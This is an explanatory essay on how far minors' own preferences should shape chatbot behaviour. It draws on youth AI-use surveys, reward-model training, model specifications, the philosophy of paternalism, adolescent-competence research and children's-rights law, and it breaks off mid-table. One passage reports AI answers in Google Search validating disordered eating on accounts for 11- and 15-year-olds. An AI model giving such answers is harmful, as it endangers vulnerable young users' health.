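# Whose preferences should shape AI behaviour when many users are minors

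## Young users, and how a chatbot's behaviour is decided

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Developers shape their behaviour mainly by training the underlying model on people's judgements of which answers are better and by writing rules for it to follow. Adults supply nearly all of those judgements and rules, but many users are minors (people under 18). It is an open question whether minors' own views should help decide how a chatbot treats them and, if so, how much and on which subjects.

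A 14-year-old and a 40-year-old might both ask a chatbot for a strict diet plan to lose ten kilos by summer. The request is ordinary from a healthy adult, and most people would say that what he eats is his own business. The 14-year-old wants the plan just as much, but she is still growing and is at an age when eating disorders often begin. Her "best interests", family law's term for what is good for a child overall, may differ from what she is asking for.

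The developer can have the chatbot write the plan for both users, which treats her as an adult, or send both to a doctor, which treats him as a child. It can also have the chatbot answer them differently, but then the service needs a way to tell the two users apart. Ignoring age is also a decision, because both users then get whichever answer training made more likely, and that training reflected someone's judgement about users.

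### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

The most detailed American figures come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. The figures in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) come from a wider Common Sense Media study of media habits, which surveyed another 1,211. Courthouse News reported the overall rate from a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teens aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. In Europe, the research network EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 25,592 people aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries. British figures come from the communications regulator Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026).

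| Source | Where | What it counts | Share, by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | US, March 2026 | Has used an AI chatbot | 58% at 9–12; 71% at 13–15; 77% at 16–17 |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | US, published October 2026 | Has used a chatbot or AI companion | 36% at 9; 55% at 11; 73% by 13 |
| Courthouse News | US, autumn 2025 | Uses AI chatbots | 64% at 13–17 |
| EU Kids Online | 17 European countries, 2025 | Used generative AI in the past month | 45% at 9–10; 62% at 11–12; 78% at 13–14; 86% at 15–16 |
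| Ofcom | UK, published May 2026 | Uses AI | 56% at 8–17; 66% at 16–17 |

These rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the countries. Even the two Common Sense surveys give different figures for children under 13 (58% in one, nearly half in the other), probably because of wording. By either figure, many children use products whose official minimum age is 13.

Within Europe, where everyone answered the same question, the range is wide: 94% in Austria, 89% in Italy, 47% in Spain, 40% in Ireland. Most of that spread comes from the youngest. Among 9- and 10-year-olds the rate was 9% in Ireland and 70% in Italy, while at 15 and 16 it was 65% and 98%. (Czechia comes out at 100% in every age group, which is almost certainly an artefact. Leaving it out would lower the European average of 72% by a point or two.)

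Schoolwork is a main use nearly everywhere. Pew Research Center found that 54% of American teens had used chatbots for schoolwork. Among young Americans who use any kind of AI, Common Sense Media found that the share was 74% at ages 9 to 12, rising to 94% at 16 and 17. In the European survey, about a third had used generative AI in the past month to write essays or stories for school, and about a third to summarise or explain a longer text.

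The diet request belongs to a smaller but substantial category. Of the young AI users in the Common Sense Media survey, 42% of those aged 9 to 12 had sought information or advice about their health or body, as had 60% of those aged 13 to 15 and 75% of those aged 16 and 17. Most of the young people surveyed would ask an adult first, but 12% would go to a chatbot first, as would 27% of daily AI users. EU Kids Online asked a stricter question and found lower numbers. In the past month, 15% had talked to generative AI about physical health or fitness, and 15% about their worries.

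In *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed teens in the United States, Brazil and France. More than 30% in the United States and Brazil often asked chatbots for advice on matters such as health or college, compared with 10 to 15% in France on any topic. The survey included only teens who already used chatbots, so these are not rates for all teens.

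Estimates of how many young people use AI for companionship depend almost entirely on what the researchers asked. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) has the highest figure, which counts any use of AI companions. Pew Research Center found that 16% of American teens used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Ofcom found that 11% of British 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend.

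Two accounts of the same American survey give conflicting figures. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported, from a study of 5,500 students by the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, that 90% had used a chatbot and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or in times of stress. In an earlier preview, the Jed Foundation had said that four in five used any type of AI and just over one in ten talked to it for companionship. OPB's broader category could explain the difference in the companionship figures, but not why more students used chatbots than used any type of AI. The students came from schools enrolled in the foundation's programmes, so neither set of figures represents the whole country.

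Several widely quoted surveys say little about minors in particular, because they mix them with young adults:

- Gallup's study of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries covers ages 15 to 22. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.
- Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey of "adolescents and young adults" in 11 countries by Young Life.
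- HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) gives 19.2% using chatbots for mental health advice, among Americans aged 12 to 21.
- A survey by Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, which put such use at 12%, runs from 13 to 24.

A 22-year-old is legally an adult and may use chatbots quite differently from a 15-year-old, so none of these percentages can be used as the rate among minors.

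This section relies heavily on surveys because chatbot companies' own records are not public. No major developer appears to publish the share of its users who are under 18. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, asks AI companies to release anonymised usage data, since only the companies can see what children ask and when children show distress. A company's count would also be flawed, because a ten-year-old on a service with a minimum age of 13 has a strong reason to enter a false birth date, and some chatbots work without an account.

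### Preference data and the reward model

The answer to the diet request depends on four layers of decisions, the earliest of which is made in training. A developer shows people a prompt and two or more possible answers, and records which one they prefer. These records are the preference data. The people are mostly paid raters who follow the developer's written guidance. Some developers also use feedback from users, or have another AI model compare the answers according to written principles.

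The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. For a prompt *x* and an answer *a* it produces a score, *r*(*x*, *a*). The usual way of connecting scores to choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split among raters. A lead of one point corresponds to about 73% choosing the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as they can. After that the chatbot itself goes through further training: it generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot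 on the choices directly.)

The formula has no term for the age of the user or the rater. The score depends on the text, so if the 14-year-old and the 40-year-old type the same words, *x* is the same, and so is the score of every possible answer. If most raters pictured an adult and preferred a full diet plan to a cautious reply, the full plan scores higher for the 14-year-old too. The scores can differ only if something in the text indicates her age and the reward model learned in training that age matters.

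Raters make the individual choices, but the developer recruits the raters, picks the prompts, writes the guidance, and decides how to combine thousands of choices into one score.

### The model specification

A model specification is a document a developer publishes to describe how its models are meant to behave. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains its models to follow the document and tests whether they do.

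The document centres on a ranking of instructions called the chain of command. Each rule in the document, and each instruction from OpenAI, an outside developer or a user, has a level of authority, and in a conflict the model should follow the higher one. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, are at the top, and neither users nor outside developers can override them. Defaults are the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference, and people can change them. For example, if a user asks the chatbot to insult him for fun, it should generally do so, despite a default against abuse.

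Defaults would probably govern most of an adult's diet plan, so he could ask for less caution and get it. For users under 18, OpenAI adds further safeguards as hard rules. The 14-year-old's stated preference would then count for less than the adult's on the points those safeguards cover.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the text, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Members of the public can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many revisions, but the company's staff decide what to adopt.

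The document also describes the behaviour OpenAI intends, so a 14-year-old may not get the responses it sets out. OpenAI usually writes it for behaviour up to three months ahead, and concedes that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it.

### Instructions and filters in the product

People mostly use AI models through products. The company that runs a product can put its own instructions before every conversation, usually where the user cannot see them. It can also run filters, which are separate programs that check requests or draft answers and block some of them. The same model could be used in a homework tutor instructed to discuss only school subjects and in a fitness app instructed to write meal plans.

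The company running the product makes these choices, and it need not be the company that built the model. It also decides whether minors using the product encounter a chatbot. Katarina, a 15-year-old in Serbia, told interviewers for EU Kids Online that her first experience of AI was on Snapchat, where "I didn't even have to install a special application".

The product layer matters especially for age, because a product may hold a user's birth date that the model lacks, and can pass it on. This information can change the model's answers a good deal. When Herlin and colleagues told each of 32 models that it was talking to a child of a given age, scores on their child-safety test rose by an average of 26 points.

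However, an AI system can still give minors harmful answers when the company has their age on file. Common Sense Media (2026) ran more than 2,600 searches on Google accounts set up for users aged 11 and 15, and reported that the AI answers in Google Search validated disordered eating and sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. The announcement gives no failure rate, so it shows that these failures happen on minors' accounts, but not how often.

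### Settings that users and parents choose

Users and parents make the last layer of decisions. Users can set a tone, give standing instructions, or let the chatbot remember facts about them. Some products let a parent link accounts, limit hours or switch features off. But users and parents can choose only among the settings the company offers. Parents and schools can turn off Google's Gemini chatbot, for example, but Common Sense Media found no way for them to turn off the AI answers in Google Search. Where a chatbot works without an account, a parent's settings may not apply.

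Parents may also misjudge what needs controlling. The Lisbon Council's *Youth self report vs parental estimates of AI use*, a chart of EU survey results, shows that 20% of parents believe their children use AI for companionship, while 5% of the young people said they did. Children can under-report, particularly on this subject, but a fourfold gap is a reason to be careful about treating a parent's preference as a good substitute for knowledge of the child.

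### Three questions that need separate answers

The diet case involves three disagreements that are easily confused but call for different kinds of evidence. The first is about whose views should count: the girl's, her parents', a dietitian's, or those of adult raters who never thought about her. This is a matter of ethics and law, and it would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. The second is whether the service can tell that she is 14. This is a matter of measurement, and the service may take her for an adult or the 40-year-old for a child. The third is whether the model will reliably give her the answer chosen for a 14-year-old, and whether anyone outside the company can check.

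## What it could mean for a minor's preference to count

People who agree that the 14-year-old's preference about the diet plan should count may still mean different things. Some may mean the message she typed, and others what she would want after a week's thought. They may also disagree about whether adults should only listen to her or let her decide.

### Five meanings of "preference"

- A momentary choice is what someone asks for or picks at the time. Preference data consist largely of these.
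- A considered preference is what she would still want after thinking it over and comparing it with the other things she wants.
- An informed preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. Reflection alone doesn't guarantee this, since a person can think for weeks about something false.
- Her best interest may differ from anything she wants, as with the diet plan.
- Later approval is what the adult she becomes will think of how people treated her.

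A developer can observe only the momentary choice. Someone has to infer the rest, and the later approval won't exist for years.

Three cases show how much these can differ. A 13-year-old boy asks a chatbot to be his girlfriend and talks to it every night. A 16-year-old girl asks which contraceptives she could use and doesn't want her parents to know. A 15-year-old boy photographs his algebra homework and asks for the answers without any teaching.

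| | Romantic partner, 13 | Contraception in confidence, 16 | Homework answers, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary choice | The role-play | The facts, and privacy | The answers |
| Considered preference | Unclear; coming back every night may be habit | Probably the same | Perhaps also to pass the exam |
| Informed preference | Depends partly on experience he lacks | Depends on someone answering her | Depends on how the exam would go |
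| Best interest | Disputed | Accurate facts; usually privacy | Usually learning |
| Later approval | Could go either way | Likely | Likelier if it taught him |

The contraception case is the easiest, because all five lead to roughly the same answer. Any conflict is mainly between the girl and her parents. Refusing to answer would also do little to protect her from an uninformed choice, because she is asking for information. Privacy is less straightforward, because if an older partner is pressuring her, the secrecy she wants may protect him.

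The boy's request for the algebra answers may conflict with something else he wants. If he hopes to pass the exam, a chatbot that makes him work through one problem serves that aim. But he may have thought about it and decided that algebra isn't worth his evening. He then prefers the answers even on reflection, and the only reason to teach him is that it is in his best interest.

The 13-year-old's case is harder. He may know perfectly well that the chatbot doesn't love him and that a company stores what he types, and still want to carry on. What he lacks is a relationship to compare it with, and no warning message can supply that. The role-play might be a harmless rehearsal, or it might take the place of friends and sleep. (Sexual content is a separate matter, and few people would defend it at 13 whatever he prefers.)

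### Being heard and deciding

In *How Should Children Be Heard?* (2003), the philosopher Harry Brighouse distinguished authoritative views from consultative ones. A person's view is authoritative when others must treat it as defining her interests in the decision at hand. Someone buying a bottle of water has this authority, and the shopkeeper shouldn't ask him to reconsider. A view is consultative when the person has a right to express it but it isn't enough to justify acting on it, even if only her own interests are at stake.

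A person's view can be authoritative even if it doesn't prevail, as the losing side's views are in a referendum where every vote counts equally. The distinction between authoritative and consultative views also applies to adults. Brighouse treats a student's wish to learn philosophy as authoritative and the student's ideas about how to learn it as consultative at best, and would discourage a beginner from reading Richard Rorty before a good deal of Quine, Putnam and Kripke. The 15-year-old with the algebra is in a similar position but, unlike an adult student, can't drop the course.

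Brighouse argues that a child's views should be at most consultative, even where an adult's would be authoritative. The adults responsible for the child have the authority, and they must find out what she wants, judge separately whether it would be good for her, and set aside their own interests. That last condition is hard to meet for a company that earns more when a 13-year-old keeps talking. Brighouse also leaves open which adults should have the authority, so the argument doesn't support giving it to a developer over a parent.

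Of Brighouse's examples, friendship is the closest to the chatbot girlfriend. Brighouse argues that children should mostly choose their own friends, and that a parent can't forbid a bad friendship but may discourage it by talking or by "manipulative diversionary tactics". Those tactics would be much harder to defend if a chatbot used them, because the boy and his parents might not notice.

Adults can learn from consulting children. Brighouse describes a survey in a deprived part of Britain in which children aged 7 to 14 ranked measures that might improve their lives. Safe, clean parks came near the top, along with stopping vicious dogs and school bullies. "More teachers and smaller classes" came last, and nobody mentioned poverty. Brighouse concludes that the list is useful evidence about the children's lives, but that a policymaker who treated it as an instruction would be evading responsibility.

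In *Balancing a Child's Best Interests and a Child's Views* (2009), David Archard and Marit Skivenes agree that a child's views aren't authoritative but deny that their value is only consultative. They hold that a child who can express a view has a fundamental right to do so and to take part in the decision. Brighouse would let divorcing parents decide custody without asking their child if the question would hurt her and they can judge her interests without her answer. On Archard and Skivenes's view, adults who decide correctly without asking a child may still have wronged her.

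Conrad (2025) goes further, arguing that children should be treated as authoritative voices in ethical debate, with their views on privacy as the example. But this is authority in a different sense, because adults can learn from a child's reasons without letting the child make the rule. A 16-year-old, for instance, may understand better than any adult rater what it would mean for her parents to read her messages.

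### The argument for overruling a child

Brighouse's position is a form of paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), defined roughly as interfering with someone's liberty only for that person's own good. A chatbot that won't give the boy algebra answers barely qualifies, since he can get them elsewhere. A law that stops every company from offering romantic role-play to minors fits the definition better. Dworkin would call it "impure" paternalism, because it restricts the companies to protect their users.

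The case for paternalism towards children draws on four philosophers. They wrote separately, but their claims fit together:

1. The case for leaving people free to run their own lives assumes mature judgement (John Stuart Mill).
2. A child's choices are not yet fully her own (Tamar Schapiro).
3. Until they are, adults should protect the freedoms she will have later, if necessary against her own wishes (Joel Feinberg).
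4. The adult she becomes will probably come to approve (Dworkin).

Adults may therefore overrule a minor for her own good. If a reader rejects only one of the premises, the conclusion still holds, but for fewer cases.

#### Mill's exclusion of children

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to coerce him. Dworkin finds two arguments for this in the book. The first is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, so outsiders who interfere will usually do so wrongly. The second is that choosing for oneself is part of being an independent person, even when one chooses badly. Mill confined the principle to people "of ripe years", so it does not protect children.

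But neither argument depends on age itself. If immature judgement justifies interference, it should justify overruling some adults and leaving some teenagers alone. Mill did allow interference with adults in certain conditions. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the exceptions include anyone delirious or "in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents full reflection. That could describe a lovesick man of 40 as easily as the 13-year-old.

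Brighouse accepts that some 14-year-olds seem to judge politics better than many lifelong voters, and that some people under 16 can make good judgements about sex. But Brighouse argues that a state can't assess everyone individually, so it needs a general rule, and a precocious child only has to wait. This argument works well enough for voting, but badly for the 16-year-old asking about contraception, who could be pregnant long before she turns 18.

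#### Schapiro's account of childhood

Schapiro writes in *What is a child?* (1999) that to treat someone like a child is roughly to act as if her life were not quite her own to lead. *Childhood and Personhood* (Schapiro, 2003) asks what could justify this. The usual answer, which Schapiro calls the proficiency argument, is that children choose badly. Howard Cohen, who argued for equal rights for children, accepted that they choose badly but denied that this justifies controlling them. Adults are often bad at legal and financial decisions, and they hire advisers whose advice they may ignore. Cohen thought children should likewise be offered help without having it imposed on them.

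Schapiro's own answer avoids this objection. What she calls the attributability argument holds that children can't yet make choices, good or bad, that are really their own. An adviser serves a client who has settled aims, which a young child doesn't have yet. Children develop a voice of their own partly through play, by trying on different selves. A 13-year-old boy's chatbot romance could be play of this kind. If so, adults have reason to leave some room for it, and not to treat the boyfriend he is pretending to be as a settled self with firm wishes.

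The premise is much less convincing for older teenagers. A 16-year-old who has thought about contraception for months, and knows why she wants it, seems to be making her own choice. *What is a child*, a commentary by the philosophy education group PLATO, questions whether the way people become unified agents matches ordinary judgements about who is a child. *On the Complementarity of the Ages of Life* objects that if childhood is a predicament to escape, it would be better to become an adult instantly, which few people believe. In *Saplings or Caterpillars*, Patrick Tomlin reads Schapiro's view as a claim about the respect and control people are owed, which leaves open how well children's lives go. That reading answers the objection about instant adulthood, but not the doubt about older teenagers.

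#### Feinberg's right to an open future

Feinberg argued that children hold some adult freedoms as "rights-in-trust", which they can't yet exercise but others can violate in advance. For example, cutting off a child's legs violates her later right to walk where she likes. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg compares the protector to a trustee who guards these rights, partly against the child herself.

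The premise gives fairly clear results in two of the cases. Learning algebra keeps careers open. An unplanned pregnancy at 16 can close them, so Feinberg's argument for overruling children supports answering the girl. The premise helps less with the boy who has a chatbot girlfriend, because it is hard to name an option he loses.

One objection is that nobody can keep every option open. An afternoon at the piano is an afternoon away from swimming, so a trustee still has to decide which options matter, and the right to an open future doesn't settle that. Another is that it can make childhood look like mere preparation. Brighouse imagines a world in which happy children reliably become unhappy adults, and finds it far from obvious that a parent there should make a child miserable. Enjoyment at 13 has value of its own. (Brighouse admits to having neglected this in earlier work.)

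#### Dworkin's future-oriented consent

Dworkin described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of the restrictions. The justification depends on "what the child will come to welcome", even if she objects now. A parent who expects the grown child to resent a restriction therefore cannot use this justification for it.

But a person's upbringing shapes how he judges it as an adult. Someone may approve of strict rules because he was raised under them, and if the boy had spent his teens with a chatbot girlfriend, he might approve of that instead. Gratitude also doesn't prove that the restriction was necessary. Many adults are glad that someone made them do their homework, but they can't know how their lives would have gone otherwise.

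It also matters who makes the wager. Dworkin had parents in mind, who know the child and will probably still be around to learn whether the child later approves. A company setting one rule for millions of 15-year-olds knows none of them. Eric Chwang, who notes that Rosemary Carter developed Dworkin's idea in more detail in 1977, considers the restriction to parents unnecessary. If Chwang is right, a company could in principle appeal to later approval, but it would need evidence of what former users think, such as interviews with people in their twenties about the limits they had at 15.

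A child loses something even when paternalism is justified, as the 13-year-old does when there is a good reason to refuse him. Small children have desires and plans too, as Anca Gheaus points out, and adult authority makes those desires more likely to go unmet.

### Competence for a particular kind of decision

The word "child" is too broad here because it covers both a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old. Competence, the ability to make a decision well enough to be left with it, also depends on the decision. Casey (2019), in *Healthy Development as a Human Right*, found no single age of psychological maturity in the research, but different ages for different abilities. Psychologists often distinguish "cold" decisions, made calmly and with time to think, from "hot" ones, made under strong emotion or pressure from others.

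*Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) is probably the largest international comparison in this literature. The researchers tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in cities in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. Each participant did a two-hour individual session with a researcher.

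The team combined the results into two scores. "Cognitive capacity" covered working memory, repeating digits backwards and producing as many words as possible in a minute. "Psychosocial maturity" covered four things:

- how well people said they resisted pressure from peers
- whether they would wait for a larger reward
- whether they learned to avoid the losing decks in a card game
- how long they paused before the first move in a planning puzzle

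Across the whole sample, cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16, while psychosocial maturity kept rising past 18. Icenogle and colleagues therefore proposed a legal age of perhaps 16 for decisions made without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and 18 or older for decisions where those might distort judgement.

By that standard, the 16-year-old typing a question about contraception is probably as competent as an adult. She may be less competent when she is with a partner who doesn't want to use any, which is a reason to give her the information beforehand. The 15-year-old can follow an argument about why practice matters nearly as well as he ever will, but late on a Sunday he struggles to wait for a larger reward. The 13-year-old is below both ages, and a romance is clearly a hot decision.

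#### How well the evidence holds up

The gap between the two scores varied by country. Cognitive capacity followed roughly the expected curve everywhere except Jordan. Psychosocial maturity showed no significant age pattern in Jordan or Kenya, levelled off in the twenties in the United States, and declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia. In *Coming of Age*, a dissertation from the same project, Icenogle (2018) reported that in some countries self-regulation reached adult levels no later than cognitive capacity. Icenogle concluded, more cautiously, that different legal ages are reasonable "at least in the U.S." and that the implications for other countries are unclear.

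The tests also differ greatly from the decisions. Remembering digits or playing a card game with a researcher in the room is very different from weighing up contraceptives or falling in love for the first time. Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009), in *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy*, had already made a similar criticism of the American study that Icenogle and colleagues set out to repeat. They argued that its narrow tests captured only a segment of each ability's development and so produced misleading age patterns. Repeating the study in more countries doesn't address this criticism.

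More recent work puts the age for calm reasoning later. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. It used 23 measures of executive function, which includes working memory, planning and holding back an impulse. Scores improved quickly from age 10 to 15 and slightly from 15 to 18, then settled at adult levels between 18 and 20. Icenogle's psychosocial score includes some of these abilities, which may explain part of the difference. Because the gains after 15 were small, a 16-year-old is close to an adult on either account.

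The idea behind the later age is in more trouble. "Dual systems" theories hold that the desire for excitement develops faster than self-control, leaving teenagers with an imbalance in between. Testing this properly means following the same people as they grow up, whereas Icenogle and colleagues compared people of different ages. Meeus, Vollebergh and colleagues (2021), in *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk*, used surveys of 7,558 young Americans between the ages of 12 and 25. Self-reported impulse control rose in all three of the groups they identified, but none followed the predicted path. One group reported more thrill-seeking than control at every age. (The surveys had only three questions on each trait, and a quarter of the participants answered only once.)

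*An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* (Murray, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,522 young people in Zurich from age 11 to 20. Only 7.4% showed a large imbalance together with high delinquency, and there was no such group among girls. Of the nine studies using emotionally charged decision tasks in a 2025 systematic review, *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions*, four found that puberty made performance worse, two found that it improved performance, and three found no effect.

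Average self-control probably improves through the teens, but the average is a poor guide to a particular 15-year-old. UNICEF's research office reached a similar view in *Growing with Rights* (2026), which calls age alone "never an adequate proxy" for capacity but accepts that the law sometimes needs fixed limits.

Judging each minor individually also has problems. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, Britain's highest court allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge if she understood it well enough. Yong (2025) argues that age, capacity and welfare all fail to provide a consistent standard, in principle or in practice. A doctor applying *Gillick* can question the girl and watch how she answers, but a chatbot has only what the user types, so a 13-year-old who writes well may seem more competent than a 17-year-old who doesn't.

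## Evolving capacities and due weight in children's rights law

Courts and legislatures have long had to decide how much weight to give a minor's view when they can't be sure how mature she is. The main international text is the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the General Assembly adopted in 1989. Every UN member state has ratified it except the United States, which signed it in 1995. The convention defines a child as anyone under 18, unless national law makes them an adult sooner, so it covers 17-year-olds as well as toddlers.

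### What Articles 3, 5 and 12 require

- Article 3 makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children by courts, legislatures, public authorities and welfare institutions, including private ones. The word "a" leaves room for other considerations, such as an adult's freedom, and these sometimes prevail.
- Article 5 requires states to respect the responsibilities, rights and duties of parents to guide a child in exercising her own rights. The guidance has to fit her "evolving capacities", so a parent should leave more to a 16-year-old than to an 8-year-old.
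- Article 12 gives every child who can form views the right to express them freely in all matters affecting her. Adults must give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child".

Suppose a 14-year-old's parents and doctor are deciding whether she should try to lose ten kilos. They have to ask her what she wants and why. Her parents may steer her, though less firmly than when she was eight. The parents and the doctor should all treat her best interests as a primary consideration. If she still wants the diet after they have talked, the articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child don't settle how much her wish counts, because they require "due weight" without saying how much that is.

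The convention differs from Brighouse's view that a child's wishes are at most consultative. Under Article 5, responsibility passes to the child gradually, so on some questions a 16-year-old's view may already be decisive.

### How the UN committee interprets the articles

The Committee on the Rights of the Child, a panel of independent experts, monitors how states apply the convention. It also publishes interpretations called general comments, which carry authority but, unlike the convention, aren't legally binding on states.

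The most detailed reading of Article 12 is the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 12, The right of the child to be heard* (2009). The committee says states should presume that a child can form a view, so she doesn't have to prove it first. It sets no minimum age and accepts play, drawing and facial expressions as ways for very young children to communicate. A child needn't know everything about the subject, and she may choose to say nothing.

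A child's maturity then affects how much her view counts. The committee describes maturity as the ability to understand a matter's implications and to express views "in a reasonable and independent manner". Age alone can't establish maturity, so adults should assess each child individually, taking more care when the decision will affect her life more.

The committee also says that adults should tell the child what is at stake, hear her somewhere that doesn't intimidate her, assess her capacity, explain how her views affected the outcome, and give her a way to complain. A developer writing a rule for 15-year-olds could follow most of these steps with a panel of teenagers, but a 15-year-old who simply gets a refusal on his screen has had almost none of them.

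A panel would have some support in the text, because the committee holds that groups of children, as well as individuals, have the right to be heard. It says people running institutions should let children comment on plans that affect large numbers of them. The committee concedes that maturity is harder to judge when children speak as a group, but wants adults to listen anyway. It doesn't read Article 12 as a general political mandate, since the drafters limited it to matters "affecting the child".

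The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child addresses children's best interests in *General comment No. 14 (2013)*. Decision-makers should evaluate how their decisions are likely to affect children and explain how they weighed those effects against other considerations. Failing to act counts as an action, so the duty applies to that too. An adult's opinion of what is good for a child can't override the child's other rights, such as the right to information. One child's interests may also differ from those of children in general.

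General comment No. 12 finds "no tension" between best interests and the right to be heard, because Article 3 sets the aim and Article 12 the method for reaching it. This is convincing about procedure, since adults who haven't asked a child may misjudge what is good for her, but less convincing about outcomes. The 13-year-old may explain very clearly why he wants to keep his chatbot girlfriend, and if the adults still think the relationship is bad for him, they have to choose between his view and their own. UNICEF's *Growing with Rights* cites the committee's partial answer that as a child matures, his views should carry more weight in working out his best interests.

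### The general comment on digital services

*General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* applies the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to the digital environment, including AI. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which issued it, consulted states and experts twice and drew on an international consultation with 709 children in 28 countries (27 according to *Growing with Rights*). Children asked what happened to their data and why companies collected it. Adolescents especially wanted free, confidential services for mental and sexual health. Some wanted more support from parents whose approach they found punitive or too restrictive.

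Several recommendations match these comments. States should give children confidential access to trustworthy health information and shouldn't require parental consent for online counselling. Parents should monitor a child's online activity only in ways that suit the child's capacities, partly because tracking software can stop a child from contacting a helpline.

This agreement doesn't prove that the children changed the text. On counselling without parental consent, for example, the committee cites its own 2016 general comment. The consultation also took place before ChatGPT existed, so the children can't have been describing today's chatbots. UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, has since consulted 208 children about what best interests mean in a digital world, and planned to publish the results in 2026.

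The passage closest to chatbot training is about product design. The committee wants states to ensure that digital companies actively engage with children and give their views "due consideration" when developing products. It doesn't specify how many children a company should consult, on which questions, or what the company should do when the children disagree with its experts.

### Assessing each child

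The best-known method of individual assessment comes from the British *Gillick* case. In 1980 the health department advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraceptives to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five daughters, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against her by three votes to two.

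Lord Scarman's test, now called Gillick competence, applies to medical treatment in general. Under it, a parent's right to decide ends when the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to "understand fully what is proposed". For contraception, he said the girl must also understand the moral and family questions, including her relationship with her parents, and the emotional effects of pregnancy and abortion.

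Lord Fraser set narrower conditions for contraception. A doctor may go ahead without the parents' consent, or even their knowledge, if satisfied that:

1. the girl will understand the advice;
2. the doctor can't persuade her to tell her parents, or to let the doctor tell them;
3. she is very likely to begin or continue having sex with or without contraception;
4. her physical or mental health is likely to suffer without the advice or treatment;
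5. her best interests require the doctor to provide it without her parents' consent.

Only one of these conditions is about what the girl understands. The rest concern her family, her likely behaviour and her welfare, so being clever is not enough to meet them all.

A child's agreement also counts for more than her refusal. In 1992 the Court of Appeal let doctors move a 16-year-old with anorexia to a specialist unit against her wishes. UNICEF's *Growing with Rights* notes that courts have typically overruled children who refused blood transfusions or other life-saving treatment on religious grounds. In practice, a minor's decision is least likely to be overruled when doctors agree with it.

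Some American states have a "mature minor" rule. Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted one in 1987, in a case about a 17-year-old who had seen an osteopath for back pain without her parents. The test takes in the minor's age, ability, experience, education, training, maturity and conduct, together with the risks of the treatment and her ability to appreciate them. It starts from presumptions: a child under 7 has no capacity, one from 7 to 13 probably lacks it, and one of 14 or over probably has it. (The state's legislature has since narrowed the rule, beginning with vaccines in 2023.)

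Illinois's Supreme Court was stricter in 1989, when a 17-year-old with leukaemia refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. It required "clear and convincing" evidence that a minor could appreciate the consequences and exercise an adult's judgement. Even with that evidence, a judge had to weigh her decision against other interests, including her parents'. Many states also have statutes that let minors consent alone to particular services, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections.

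Removing legal age limits does not guarantee that each child is assessed individually. France removed its age limits for hearing children in family cases, but a study described in UNICEF's *Growing with Rights* found that judges had set their own, usually somewhere between 7 and 12. The judges were also more willing to hear a child who had siblings. Two equally mature 9-year-olds could therefore be treated differently depending on which judge they saw.

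The standard is also higher for minors than for adults. A 15-year-old may have to show that she fully understands an operation before she can consent to it, whereas the law presumes that an adult can consent even if he barely understands it.

### Setting a fixed age

For many decisions, the law sets an age and ignores individual differences. Medical treatment is an area where countries combine the two methods.

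| Decision | Where | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to data processing by online services | European Union | 16, or a lower age that a country chooses, down to 13 |
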